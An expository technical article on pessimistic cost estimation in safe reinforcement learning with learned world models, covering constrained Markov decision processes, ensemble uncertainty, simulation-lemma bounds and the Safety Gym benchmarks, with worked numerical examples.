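# Pessimistic Cost Estimation in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned World Models

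## Background: constrained decision problems, learned models and two kinds of uncertainty

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a program that chooses actions, by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's policy (the rule that turns situations into actions) to increase the total reward. Some errors do damage, which hardly matters in a simulator but does matter in the physical world. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gives the example of a factory robot that moves erratically at the start of its training and can hit people working nearby. Safe reinforcement learning is the study of agents that keep such harm within limits during and after training.

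One way to reduce accidents is to let the agent learn a model of its environment and practise inside the model. The model will be wrong in places, so a policy that looks harmless in the model can be dangerous in the environment itself. Pessimistic cost estimation methods address this by raising the predicted cost wherever the model is based on too little data, so that the agent avoids those regions until more data arrive.

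### The constrained decision problem

In one example task, a small robot on an open floor earns reward for reaching a goal marked by a green circle, after which a new goal appears somewhere else. Other circles mark hazards. The robot can drive through them, but every time step it spends inside one counts as unsafe. The shortest way to the next goal often crosses a hazard.

Researchers usually describe such a problem as a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It has a set of states s (where the robot is, how fast it moves, where the circles lie), a set of actions a (how hard to drive, how sharply to turn) and transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a) for the next state s′. Each step also yields two numbers, a reward r and a cost c. For the robot, c is 1 on a step inside a hazard and 0 on every other step. Write J(π) for the expected total reward of an episode under policy π, and J_c(π)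 for the expected total cost:

J(π) = E[Σₜ rₜ]  and  J_c(π) = E[Σₜ cₜ]

The agent has to

maximise J(π) over all policies π, subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where d is the budget, a number that a person picks in advance. A policy that meets the constraint is feasible.

The details of the problem vary between papers. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) gives each kind of unsafe behaviour its own cost and budget. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Bastani and colleagues, 2021) discounts future costs, multiplying the cost t steps ahead by γᵗ, for some γ just below 1. Discounting changes what a budget means, because with γ = 0.99 a robot that stayed in a hazard forever, at a cost of 1 per step, would have a total cost of only 100.

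The constraint limits the average total cost per episode. If each unsafe step costs 1 and every other step costs 0, a robot that spends 50 steps in hazards in half of its episodes and none in the other half exactly meets a budget of d = 25. The probability of any unsafe step in an episode cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, so a budget of d = 0.1 caps that probability at 10%, while d = 25 doesn't limit it. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, mention stricter alternatives, such as limiting the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds some level, or limiting the average cost over the worst fraction of episodes. Ma et al. and As et al. both constrain the expected cost.

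Subtracting a penalty for each unsafe step from the reward would give a simpler problem with a single objective, but the designer cannot work out which penalties are useful without already knowing which policies the robot will find. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot has two sensible policies. A bold one reaches 20 goals per episode with 60 unsafe steps, and a careful one reaches 12 goals with 10 unsafe steps. With one point per goal and a penalty of w per unsafe step, the bold policy scores 20 − 60w and the careful one 12 − 10w. The bold policy scores higher when w is below 0.16. When w is above 1.2, the careful policy's score is negative, and the robot does best by standing still. The useful penalties are therefore between 0.16 and 1.2.

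Ray and colleagues argue more generally that nobody can check, before running the algorithm, which fine corresponds to the intended safety requirement. They add that a fixed fine, even a well-chosen one, does not address safety during training. OpenAI gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays for each collision. If the trips pay well enough, reckless driving is profitable. A budget expresses the requirement directly, and once the robot is under budget, it gains nothing by lowering the cost further.

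One objection comes from research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to behave as their users intend. Somebody still has to write the cost function, and a gap in it produces an unsafe agent just as a bad reward function does, so constraints may only move the problem from the reward function to the cost function. Ray and colleagues reply that techniques for learning reward functions from human data also work for cost functions, and that a rule against hitting people should carry over from task to task better than a description of the task does. They acknowledge that the second claim is a conjecture. Pessimism does not answer the objection either, since an inflated cost estimate protects only against harms that the cost function measures.

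Many algorithms for CMDPs do penalise cost internally, but they adjust the weight of the penalty during training. This weight is called a Lagrange multiplier, written λ. The agent maximises J(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d), and after each round of policy improvement the algorithm sets λ to max(0, λ + μ(J_c(π) − d)), where μ is a step size. As and colleagues use this rule. λ rises when the policy's cost is over budget and falls, though never below zero, when it is under. In the invented example, take d = 25, μ = 0.001 and a starting λ of 0.10. The bold policy is best at that value, and its cost of 60 raises λ to 0.135 and then to 0.170. Now the careful policy is best, and its cost of 10 lowers λ to 0.155, where the bold policy is best again. The exact solution is to use the bold policy in 30% of episodes and the careful policy in the rest, for an average cost of 25 and 14.4 goals. Real training runs oscillate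 in a similar way. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, found that costs under a Lagrangian version of PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, oscillated around the limit more conspicuously than under Constrained Policy Optimization, a method without a running multiplier, and that using a controller to adjust the multiplier damped the oscillations.

### Practising inside a learned model

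Model-free algorithms adjust the policy directly from real experience, but they need a lot of it, including unsafe experience. Ray and colleagues trained even their simplest robots for ten million steps. They also observed that a standard model-free learner that does not store old data must keep having unsafe experiences to keep learning about them, and they singled out model-based methods as interesting for this reason.

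Model-based learning repeats a loop:

1. The robot drives around under some initial policy, often a random one, and stores every transition: state, action, reward, cost and next state.
2. A learning algorithm fits a model to the stored data. The model predicts the next state from the present state and action and, where these are unknown, the reward and the cost.
3. The agent improves its policy inside the model, with simulated experience only.
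4. The robot runs the improved policy in the real environment, adds the new transitions to the store, and returns to step 2.

Step 2 is harder when unsafe steps are rare, because a classifier trained mostly on safe data can score well by labelling every step "safe". In *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2020) therefore kept safe and unsafe data in separate buffers and limited the ratio between them in training.

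The problem arises at step 3, where the agent checks the budget against the model and so ensures only that the *predicted* cost is low. Each simulated step starts from the previous prediction, so a small error in heading grows into a large error in position after thirty steps. Policy improvement makes this worse because it favours errors that make the policy look better than it is. As and colleagues describe this as a kind of overfitting. Suppose that 100 routes to the goal cross a hazard, and that the model has a 1% chance of wrongly predicting each one to be free of cost, independently. The chance that it makes this mistake for at least one route is then 63%. The agent will prefer such a route to every safe detour because it is also shorter.

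Liu and colleagues illustrate the same situation with two routes past a patch of flames. One stays well clear of the fire. The other reaches the goal sooner, and a single prediction may show it missing the fire, but the uncertainty around that prediction is wide enough to include paths that enter the flames.

As a baseline for their own method, Ma and colleagues ran a model-based agent with no allowance for model error. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose cost is its speed, the cost limit was 152. After 100,000 steps the agent's cost was 198, and it had broken the limit in 80 of its 100 or so training episodes. Model error may not explain all of the excess, because the agent planned only 30 steps ahead. A second experiment isolates model error better by using an 8 × 8 grid small enough to solve exactly at every round. There the agent without an allowance finished within the limit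 on average and close to the best possible reward, but about 10 of its 30 intermediate policies broke the limit before more data had corrected the model. Ma and colleagues also prove a bound on the gap between predicted and true cost, which is the starting point for the formal theory of pessimism.

### Training a policy or planning each step

Step 3 of the loop does not specify how the agent uses the model. LAMBDA, the agent of As and colleagues, trains a policy network on imagined trajectories. The model rolls forward for a fixed number of steps while the policy picks the actions, and a critic network predicts the total future reward or cost from the last imagined state. Because the model is differentiable, the algorithm can calculate how a small change to the policy would alter the predicted reward and cost, and adjust the policy accordingly. Choosing an action then takes little compute,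 since the policy network turns the current state into an action in one pass.

The agent can instead plan afresh at every real step. It searches for a good sequence of actions over a short horizon, carries out the first action, observes the result and searches again. Engineers call this model predictive control. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) uses it partly because it is simple to implement and needs no gradients. An improved model also takes effect at once, because there is no policy network to retrain. The weakness is that the planner ignores whatever lies beyond its horizon. A robot that plans twelve steps ahead can enter a pocket between hazards, because every twelve-step plan into it is safe, and then find no safe way out. The planner of Liu and colleagues has a short horizon and no critic,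 and As and colleagues criticise it for this weakness.

For the search itself, planners commonly use the cross-entropy method, which keeps a Gaussian distribution over action sequences and moves it toward the good ones. Wen and Topcu (2018), in *Constrained Cross-Entropy Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, added a constraint on expected cost and gave conditions under which the method converges. Their version searched over the parameters of a policy; Liu and colleagues moved the idea to action sequences inside a learned model. In the form that Ma and colleagues use, one planning step runs as follows:

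1. Sample N action sequences from the current Gaussian.
2. Simulate each sequence in the model and add up its predicted reward and predicted cost.
3. Count the sequences whose predicted cost is within budget. If there are at least E of them, keep the E with the highest reward. If there are fewer, keep the E sequences with the lowest cost, whatever their reward.
4. Refit the mean and variance of the Gaussian to the sequences kept, known as the elites.
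5. Repeat for a fixed number of rounds. The final mean is the plan, and the robot carries out its first action.

Suppose a planner compares six action sequences, keeps two elites and has a cost budget of 1 over the planning horizon. The predicted (reward, cost) pairs are (9, 4), (8, 2), (7, 0), (6, 1), (5, 0) and (3, 0). Four sequences are within budget, and the two with the highest rewards, (7, 0) and (6, 1), become the elites. If their first steering commands are −0.6 and −0.4, the next round samples first commands around −0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the six costs were instead 4, 2, 3, 1, 5 and 6, only one sequence would be within budget, so the elites would be the two with the lowest costs, 1 and 2, and the sequence with a reward of 9 would be excluded. On HalfCheetah, Ma and colleagues used 500 sequences of 30 actions, 50 elites and five rounds, which makes 75,000 simulated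 steps for every real one, before counting the several networks that make up the model.

The fallback rule in step 3 varies between implementations. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) uses a version of Wen and Topcu's rule that ranks candidates by the number and size of their constraint violations, and uses reward only when there are enough feasible candidates to fill the elite set. Liu and colleagues switch to the lowest-cost samples only when no sample is feasible. Their rule makes better use of the feasible samples, but one lucky sequence can then determine the whole next distribution.

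None of these versions needs a penalty, because safety comes strictly before reward. As a result, a robot that can stand still can always satisfy the ranking by doing so. *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues, 2026) constructs such a case. A forbidden region lies across the lane from start to goal, and the two rules are to stay in the lane and to avoid the region, so the agent cannot reach the goal without breaking one of them. In 40 runs, Wen and Topcu's method broke neither rule and never reached the goal, while a variant that gives up the less important rule reached it every time. In a second task, where a pusher had to move a block to a nearby goal and could obey both rules, the method did so and performed about as well as the variant. Pessimism can turn a task of the second kind into one of the first, because it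 enlarges the area treated as dangerous and may close the last open route.

### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

A model's predictions can be uncertain for two reasons. Epistemic uncertainty comes from too little data. If the robot has never driven in the far corner, for example, the model's predictions there are guesswork. Epistemic uncertainty shrinks as data arrive and would vanish with unlimited data. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment. If the wheels slip by a random amount each time, more data won't make the slip predictable.

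A cost estimate should treat the two kinds of uncertainty differently. If the robot sometimes slips at random into a hazard, that risk is part of the true expected cost, and a good model accounts for it by simulating the slip. An added penalty for this randomness would remain however much data the robot collected, and would keep it off slippery floor that the model already describes correctly. A penalty for epistemic uncertainty disappears once the robot has collected enough data.

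Chua and colleagues obtain both quantities from a probabilistic ensemble, a group of neural networks trained on the same task. Each network outputs a mean and a variance for the next state. The training loss divides the squared error by the predicted variance and adds the logarithm of that variance, so it is lowest when the predicted variance roughly matches the scatter in the data. Each network trains on its own sample, drawn at random with replacement from the full data. The networks learn nearly the same function where data are plentiful but can disagree where data are scarce. Chua and colleagues found that five networks were enough in all their experiments.

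For B networks with means μ_b and variances σ_b², the variance of the combined prediction splits into two parts:

total variance = average of the σ_b² + variance of the μ_b around their own mean

The first part estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The second is the disagreement, and estimates epistemic uncertainty. Here are invented predictions of how far along its path, in metres, the robot will be after one second:

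| Place | Means of the five networks | Standard deviation predicted by each | Average predicted variance | Variance of the means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar stretch of floor | 0.98, 0.99, 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 | 0.1 | 0.0100 | 0.0002 |
| Unvisited corner | 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 | 0.1 | 0.0100 | 0.0800 |

The average prediction is 1.0 metre in both places. If a hazard starts at 1.3 metres, an agent that uses only the average will drive on in both. In the corner, though, one of the five networks predicts that the robot will end up inside the hazard. Liu and colleagues charge the cost of a step if any network predicts it, which is already a form of pessimism.

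Working systems do not always separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Liu and colleagues use networks that output a single point, so their ensemble measures only the disagreement between networks. For tasks without images, Ma and colleagues use the largest standard deviation that any network predicts, which would give both rows of the table the same penalty. That standard deviation may still rise in unfamiliar places, but Chua and colleagues warn that a network's predicted variance takes arbitrary values far from its training data.

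Predictions over many steps must carry uncertainty forward from one step to the next. Chua and colleagues start simulated copies of the robot, called particles, from the same state and assign each to one network. At every step, each particle moves to a state drawn at random from its network's prediction. If each particle keeps its network for the whole trajectory, the spread among particles with the same network reflects aleatoric uncertainty, and the differences between the networks' groups reflect epistemic uncertainty. In the comparisons in *HopCast* (2025), this procedure gave better-calibrated uncertainty on average than passing on only the mean or merging all the predictions into one Gaussian at each step. A more recent scheme, Infoprop, measures epistemic uncertainty separately at each simulated step and restricts simulation to the region where the model is certain enough. *Dyna-Style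 Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies Infoprop to safe learning.

Disagreement among an ensemble's networks is evidence that their predictions are unreliable, but agreement is weaker evidence that they are reliable, because networks with the same design and overlapping data can make the same errors. In some of the experiments in *HopCast*, an ensemble's uncertainty levelled off over a long prediction while the model was still overconfident. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) treat agreement as a sign of reliability only if the networks are flexible enough to represent the true dynamics. They also find that in world models learned from images, disagreement can shrink while the error over a long imagined trajectory stays high.

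### Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium

The robot among the hazards comes from Safety Gym, a suite of simulated environments that OpenAI released in November 2019. Ray and colleagues describe the suite in detail. Safety Gym has three robots. Point moves in the plane, with one control for turning and one for driving. Car has two independently driven wheels and must coordinate them both to steer and to go straight. Doggo has four legs with three controls each, and must learn to walk before it can do anything else.

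Each robot can face any of three tasks. In Goal it drives to a series of target circles, in Button it presses whichever of several buttons is lit, and in Push it pushes a box into a target circle. Besides hazards, the unsafe elements include fragile vases, fixed pillars, moving objects called gremlins and, in Button, the wrong buttons. Level 0 of each task has no unsafe elements, level 1 has some and level 2 has many packed densely, so PointGoal2 is the Point robot on the Goal task at level 2. The layout changes at random at the start of each episode, so an agent cannot memorise a safe path. By default the robot senses nearby objects by kind through a simulated lidar. As and colleagues replace this with a first-person camera image of 64 × 64 pixels, which is much harder for a model to predict.

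An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and each step costs 1 if the robot does anything unsafe and 0 otherwise. Ray and colleagues set the budget at 25, so a feasible policy may spend up to 2.5% of its time doing something unsafe. Later work has largely kept this budget as a convention for comparing algorithms, but it would be unacceptable for a machine working next to people. Other tests are stricter. For example, Ma and colleagues allow no skidding in a car-racing task.

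Ray and colleagues recommend three measurements. The reward return is the average total reward of an episode, and the cost return is the average total cost, which should end up at or below the budget of 25. The cost rate measures harm during training and is the total cost incurred in training divided by the number of training steps. A run whose average episode met the budget has a cost rate of at most 25/1,000 = 0.025. They rank any agent over budget below any agent within it, and compare agents within budget on both reward return and cost rate.

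The cost rate has limitations, some of which its inventors point out. An agent that incurs a cost of 25 in every episode gets the same score as one that alternates between 0 and 50. Low costs later in a long run can also offset high costs at the start. With a cost of 100 in each of the first 100 episodes and 10 in each of the next 900, the cost rate is 0.019, well below the limit, although the agent spent its first 100 episodes at four times the budget. Many papers don't report the cost rate. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that benchmark comparisons commonly use only the reward and cost of the final policy, which don't measure how much damage the agent did while learning.

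Safety-Gymnasium, by Ji and colleagues, succeeds Safety Gym, which depended on a software interface to its physics simulator that lost support after 2021. The new suite works with the simulator directly. It keeps the three robots and three tasks and adds two robots, Racecar and the four-legged Ant, along with running, circling and speed-limited tasks, multi-agent versions and more realistic scenes for agents that receive only camera images. Ji and colleagues also use a cost limit of 25 in their comparisons. They retuned Point and Car to stop them from oscillating, so PointGoal1 scores are not strictly comparable between the two suites.

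## What a pessimistic cost estimate is: the worst plausible model and the uncertainty penalty

A pessimistic cost estimate replaces a learned model's predicted cost with a higher number, which is meant to exceed the true expected cost even though the agent's knowledge is incomplete. Two definitions are common. The worst-case estimate is the highest expected cost under any model consistent with the data. The penalised estimate uses one average model and adds an uncertainty penalty to the cost of every step. The penalised estimate is far easier to compute, and with a large enough penalty weight it is at least as high as the worst-case estimate.

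### The two definitions

Suppose the agent has a mean model μ, which predicts the next state as μ(s, a) plus random noise, and an uncertainty σ(s, a), which is large where data are scarce. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, define the plausible set F as all models that stay within β uncertainties of the mean:

F = { f : |f(s, a) − μ(s, a)| ≤ β σ(s, a) for every s and a }

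The inequality has to hold for each component of the state separately. Write J_c(π, f) for the expected total cost of policy π if f were the true dynamics. The worst-case estimate is

J_worst(π) = max over f in F of J_c(π, f)

If the model is calibrated, F contains the true dynamics with probability at least 1 − δ, and the true cost is then at most J_worst(π). Wendl and colleagues intersect each new set with all earlier ones, so the estimate for a given policy never rises as data arrive.

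The penalised estimate is

J_pen(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( c(sₜ, aₜ) + λ_pessimism ‖σ(sₜ, aₜ)‖ ) ]

where the states come from the mean model and ‖σ‖ is the length of the uncertainty vector.

The earlier ensemble example shows how the estimates differ. On the familiar floor and in the unvisited corner alike, the average predicted position after one second was 1.0 metre, with noise of 0.1, and a hazard started at 1.3 metres. Let σ be the standard deviation of the five networks' means, β = 2 and the penalty weight 20, and let the robot pay 1 if it ends the second inside the hazard:

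| Place | σ | Expected cost, mean model | Worst-case estimate | Penalised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar stretch of floor | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.28 |
| Unvisited corner | 0.283 | 0.001 | 0.996 | 5.66 |

Both estimates are higher at the corner than elsewhere. The worst plausible model shifts the robot's expected position there to 1.57 metres, well inside the hazard, and the resulting estimate is still a possible cost. The penalised estimate is over five times the highest possible cost.

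The worst case is hard to compute over a whole episode. In *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026), every plausible model has the form μ + βησ, where η is a function with values between −1 and 1. Finding the worst model then means training a second agent that chooses η to hurt the first. This second agent can probably do more harm than the real dynamics would, because F doesn't limit how abruptly η changes. It could push the robot left at one spot and right a centimetre further on. The search also needs one extra control per state dimension, so HalfCheetah, with 6 controls and 17 state dimensions, needs 23 in total. Searching for the *best* plausible model, to encourage exploration, is difficult for the same reason, and in *SOMBRL*, Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) consider it prohibitive for high-dimensional problems.

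### From model error to cost error

The penalised estimate relies on what Ma and colleagues call the cost simulation lemma, which limits how far a policy's true cost can exceed its cost in the model. They adapted the argument from *MOPO* (2020), which learns from a fixed dataset and subtracts a penalty from the reward, and extended it to costs and budgets.

Let T be the true transition probabilities, T̂ the learned ones, and V(s) the true expected future cost from state s under the policy. Imagine that the robot spends its first k steps in the model and all later steps in the real environment. With k = 0 its expected cost is the true one, and as k grows it approaches the modelled one. Raising k by one changes a single transition, which now follows T̂ instead of T. After that transition the robot is in the real environment either way, where its expected future cost is V. Adding up these changes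 gives an exact formula:

true cost − modelled cost = E[ Σₜ γᵗ⁺¹ ( average of V(s′) under T − average of V(s′) under T̂ ) ]

The outer expectation is over trajectories in the model, so the agent can estimate it by simulation. But the agent cannot compute the expression in brackets, because it depends on T and V, which the agent does not know.

Ma and colleagues therefore bound the bracket with an integral probability metric, which measures the distance between two probability distributions. It takes a class of functions, compares each function's average under the two distributions, and returns the largest difference. If the class contains V, up to a scale factor, the metric limits the bracket even if V is unknown.

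If the class contains all functions with values between 0 and 1, the metric is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of next states. If the model puts the chance of landing in a hazard at 10% and the true chance is 40%, the distance is at least 0.3. The class of functions that change by at most 1 per unit of distance between states gives the Wasserstein distance, under which a prediction that is off by a centimetre counts for little. *MOPO* prefers total variation unless the designer has prior knowledge, because it is usually impossible to verify that the value function is smooth enough to use the Wasserstein distance.

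When each step costs between 0 and 1, V lies between 0 and V_max = 1/(1 − γ). Write D(s, a) for the total variation distance between T and T̂ after action a in state s. The lemma becomes

true cost ≤ E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( c(sₜ, aₜ) + γ V_max D(sₜ, aₜ) ) ]

with the expectation again over modelled trajectories. D is still unknown, but any function u(s, a) that is at least as large as D can replace it. The penalty for a step is then γ V_max u(s, a), and a policy whose penalised cost is within budget is within budget in reality.

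The bound on the gap holds in both directions, so the modelled cost exceeds the true cost by at most the total penalty. The penalised estimate adds that penalty to the modelled cost, so it exceeds the true cost by at most twice the total penalty. A policy therefore stays admissible if its true cost plus twice its penalty is within budget. *MOPO*'s reward guarantee has the same factor of two. *MOPO* also argues that a soft penalty has an advantage over ending a simulated episode as soon as uncertainty passes a threshold, because the agent can take a few uncertain steps and return to familiar ground. Under a cost constraint, the penalty for those steps counts against the same budget as real harm.

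### The tabular theorem and its numbers

If the environment has finitely many states and actions, the agent can estimate each transition probability by counting. Ma and colleagues show that it can then use

u(s, a) = √( |S| / (8 n(s, a)) · ln(4 |S| |A| / δ) )

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and n(s, a) is how often the agent has tried action a in state s. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy that is feasible with this penalty is feasible in the real environment.

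With 64 states, 4 actions, δ = 0.1 and 500 visits to each state-action pair, the logarithm is ln(10,240) = 9.23 and the fraction in front of it is 64/4,000 = 0.016, so u = √0.148 = 0.384. If γ = 0.99 and costs are at most 1, V_max is 100 and the penalty is 0.99 × 100 × 0.384 = 38 per step, although the true cost of a step can't exceed 1.

A single step may need such a penalty because the penalty has to cover all the future cost that a wrong transition can leave out of the estimate. Suppose a robot is stuck in a hazard that it can never leave, at a true discounted cost of 100. The model wrongly gives it a 38.4% chance of escaping to safety at each step, so it predicts a cost of only 2.56. Adding 38.05 to the cost of each modelled step in the hazard raises the estimate to 2.56 × 39.05 ≈ 100, which matches the true cost.

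In this example only the hazard is uncertain. With 500 visits to every state-action pair, the penalty is 38 on every step of every policy, for a total of 3,805, although no policy's true cost can exceed 100. No policy is then feasible under any useful budget. The penalty is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of visits, so lowering it to 1 per step takes about 724,000 visits to each pair. With fewer than 74 visits, u exceeds 1, the maximum possible total variation distance. Ma and colleagues tested their method on a grid of this size with 15,000 samples, an average of 59 per pair. They acknowledge that the theoretical penalty can make the problem infeasible, and in practice they use κ/√n(s, a) with an adjustable weight κ.

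Part of the excess comes from the constants. For the same data, a sharper standard inequality for observed frequencies gives u = 0.23 and a penalty of 23. If the agent also knows that each move can reach at most four cells, the penalty falls to about 10. In their proof, Ma and colleagues define their metric with functions between −1 and 1, which makes it twice the total variation distance, but then treat the two as equal. This inconsistency is harmless because costs are never negative, so V/V_max lies between 0 and 1 and the total variation distance itself is enough.

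The lemma is also loose. In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel and Parr (2024) trace this to how standard proofs add up errors. These proofs count a further 38.4% of the probability as misplaced at every step, so the total exceeds 100% after three steps. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the true and modelled distributions must still overlap, and derive a bound that no proof can improve without further assumptions. For these numbers their bound is 97.4, compared with 3,805 from the standard lemma, but the difference in cost cannot exceed 100 anyway, so the new bound is still almost uninformative. The stuck robot attains it exactly, because its true and predicted costs differ by 97.4. If the agent knows only that the model's error is at most 0.384 at every step, a better proof cannot make up for the missing data.

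The guarantee so far covers one round of learning. To cover all K policies used in training, Ma and colleagues allow each a failure probability of δ/K, which changes the logarithm in the penalty to ln(4K |S| |A| / δ). The penalty grows slowly with K, from 38 for one policy to 44.5 for K = 30 and about 50 for K = 1,000. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy that solves the penalised problem during training is then safe, provided the problem has a solution each time.

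### When the penalty covers the worst case

Counting does not work when states are continuous. For that setting, Wendl and colleagues prove that the penalised estimate is at least as high as the worst case over the plausible set:

true cost ≤ J_worst(π) ≤ J_pen(π)

The inequality on the left needs only a calibrated model. The one on the right needs Gaussian noise, a bounded cost and a sufficiently large penalty weight, for which Wendl and colleagues give the formula

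λ_pessimism = C · γ/(1 − γ) · (1 + √m) · β / σ_noise

Here m is the number of state dimensions, σ_noise is the standard deviation of the environment's noise, and C is an upper bound on both the cost of a step and the model's prior uncertainty. The proof applies a bound by Sukhija and colleagues on the gap between a policy's return under the mean model and under the true dynamics. Wendl and colleagues use the result to decide when their agent should switch to a policy known to be safe.

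The factor γ/(1 − γ) is the length of the future that one error can affect, as in the tabular case. The noise is in the denominator because it blurs the difference between models. Suppose two models predict positions 2 centimetres apart. With noise of 10 centimetres, their distributions of next states overlap almost completely, but with noise of 1 millimetre they hardly overlap, and the bound has to cover entirely different futures. In the corner example, β/σ_noise was 2/0.1 = 20, which gave the weight of 20. That example had one step and one dimension. For γ = 0.99, C = 1 and four dimensions, the full formula gives 99 × 3 × 20 = 5,940, so an uncertainty of 1 centimetre adds 59 to the cost of a step.

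The weight grows without limit as the noise disappears, so this approach doesn't work for a perfectly deterministic machine. The usual alternative is to assume that nearby states lead to nearby next states and similar costs. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) avoids that assumption because the resulting bounds can grow exponentially with episode length. If errors can grow by 10% per step, for example, they can be about 14,000 times larger after 100 steps.

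The penalised estimate is higher than the cost under the worst plausible model, but computing it does not require searching for that model. The agent simulates one model and adds an uncertainty penalty to each cost, so any standard method for learning a cost critic still works.

The two definitions are also related less formally. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) derives uncertainty penalties on reward from a worst-case problem in which the opponent must keep its average departure from the learned model below a limit. Replacing the limit with a penalty on the opponent for each unit of departure gives a "soft" robust problem. On this reading, the weight used in practice on the uncertainty penalty sets how easily the opponent may depart from the model. This weight can be smaller than a proof would require, but then the estimate is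 not guaranteed to lie above the true cost.

### The maximum over a few sampled models

A common shortcut is to simulate the policy in N sampled models, often the members of an ensemble, and take the highest of the N predicted costs. This needs no penalty weight and cannot return an impossible cost, but it covers only the sampled models.

Suppose the true dynamics are exchangeable with the N sampled models, as they would be if all were drawn from the same distribution. The policy then has N + 1 costs, one true and N simulated, and each is equally likely to be the highest. Ignoring ties, the true cost exceeds every simulated cost with probability 1/(N + 1), which is 17% for five models and 9% for ten. Reducing it to 1% takes 99 models. This calculation does not show how large the excess will be or whether the true cost will exceed the budget.

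It also assumes that the policy was fixed before the models were sampled. An agent that optimises its policy against the samples favours the errors they share, just as it favours the errors of a single model. Suppose it can choose among 100 routes. Fifty are known to be safe, and each of the others has a 30% chance of being dangerous, independently in every sampled model and in reality. About eight of the doubtful routes will look safe in all five models. If those are the shortest, the agent takes one of them, and its risk is still 30%, because the samples added no information about which routes are really dangerous.

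Vignola and colleagues obtain a guarantee by drawing enough models for one of them to be close to the truth everywhere, which covers every policy at once. They sample from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. For at least one sample to lie within a distance ζ of the true dynamics with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to draw

M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − exp(−m (B²/2 + φ(ζ))))

models. B limits how far the truth may depart from the prior mean, and φ(ζ) grows as ζ shrinks. With the invented values B = 1, φ(ζ) = 2 and δ = 0.1, four state dimensions require about 50,700 models and 17 dimensions more than 10¹⁸. The agent must also lower its budget to cover the remaining distance ζ. For an episode of 1,000 steps with four dimensions, unit costs and noise of 0.1, the reduction is 20 million times ζ. Vignola and colleagues describe the number of samples as a conservative worst-case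 figure and report that far fewer were enough in their experiments.

### When the truth lies outside the model class

All these arguments fail if the model class cannot represent the environment. Suppose a robot's stopping distance in metres is half the square of its speed, and an ensemble of straight-line models is trained on speeds between 0 and 1 metre per second. At 2 metres per second, the best straight line predicts a stopping distance of 0.92 metres, but the true distance is 2 metres. With plenty of data, all the ensemble's members lie close to that line. If a hazard begins 1.5 metres ahead, every model predicts that the robot will stop in time, and it will drive half a metre into the hazard. Even with five thousand models instead of five, the largest predicted distance would almost certainly be below the true one. More data from low speeds would reduce the spread of the predictions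 without correcting this error.

The penalised estimate fails in the same way, because it also takes its uncertainty from the spread of the models. *MOPO* acknowledges that its practical error estimate has no theoretical guarantee, and recommends a larger penalty weight where the estimate is too low. Vignola and colleagues note a related limit of scenario optimisation, which enforces constraints on sampled cases. Its guarantee covers further cases from the sampling distribution, but not the real system, which is fixed and may not come from that distribution. Their own guarantee instead assumes that the true dynamics satisfy a smoothness condition with a known bound B.

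The tabular theorem is safer in this respect because a table of probabilities can represent any transition between the listed states. It still assumes that the list is complete. If the robot brakes worse when its battery is low but the state omits the battery's charge, the counts mix data from two environments, and the guarantee no longer holds.

### Pessimism and aversion to chance

Pessimism about cost addresses epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the agent's incomplete knowledge of the environment. It is easy to confuse with risk aversion. A risk-averse agent guards against aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness that remains even when it knows the environment perfectly. For example, it may limit the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average cost over the worst fraction of episodes.

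Suppose the robot can take either a slippery shortcut or a corridor. It has often taken the shortcut, and its data show that the robot slides into a hazard in 5% of those episodes, at a cost of 200, and otherwise incurs no cost. It has never taken the corridor. Nine plausible models predict a cost of 10 there in every episode, and a tenth model predicts 60 in every episode.

| Route | Average cost over the plausible models | Worst-case estimate | CVaR of the worst 10% of episodes, under the likeliest model |
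|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery shortcut | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Unexplored corridor | 15 | 60 | 10 |

With a limit of 25, a pessimistic agent takes the shortcut and avoids the corridor, while an agent that limits CVaR in its most likely model takes the corridor and avoids the shortcut. One trip through the corridor would reveal its true cost and set the worst-case estimate to 10 or 60, but no amount of data would lower the shortcut's CVaR.

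The budget limits only the average cost, so a policy with a pessimistic guarantee can still have bad episodes. The shortcut is certain to satisfy a budget of 25, even though one episode in twenty costs 200. The high probability in the theorem of Vignola and colleagues refers to randomness in learning and in sampling models.

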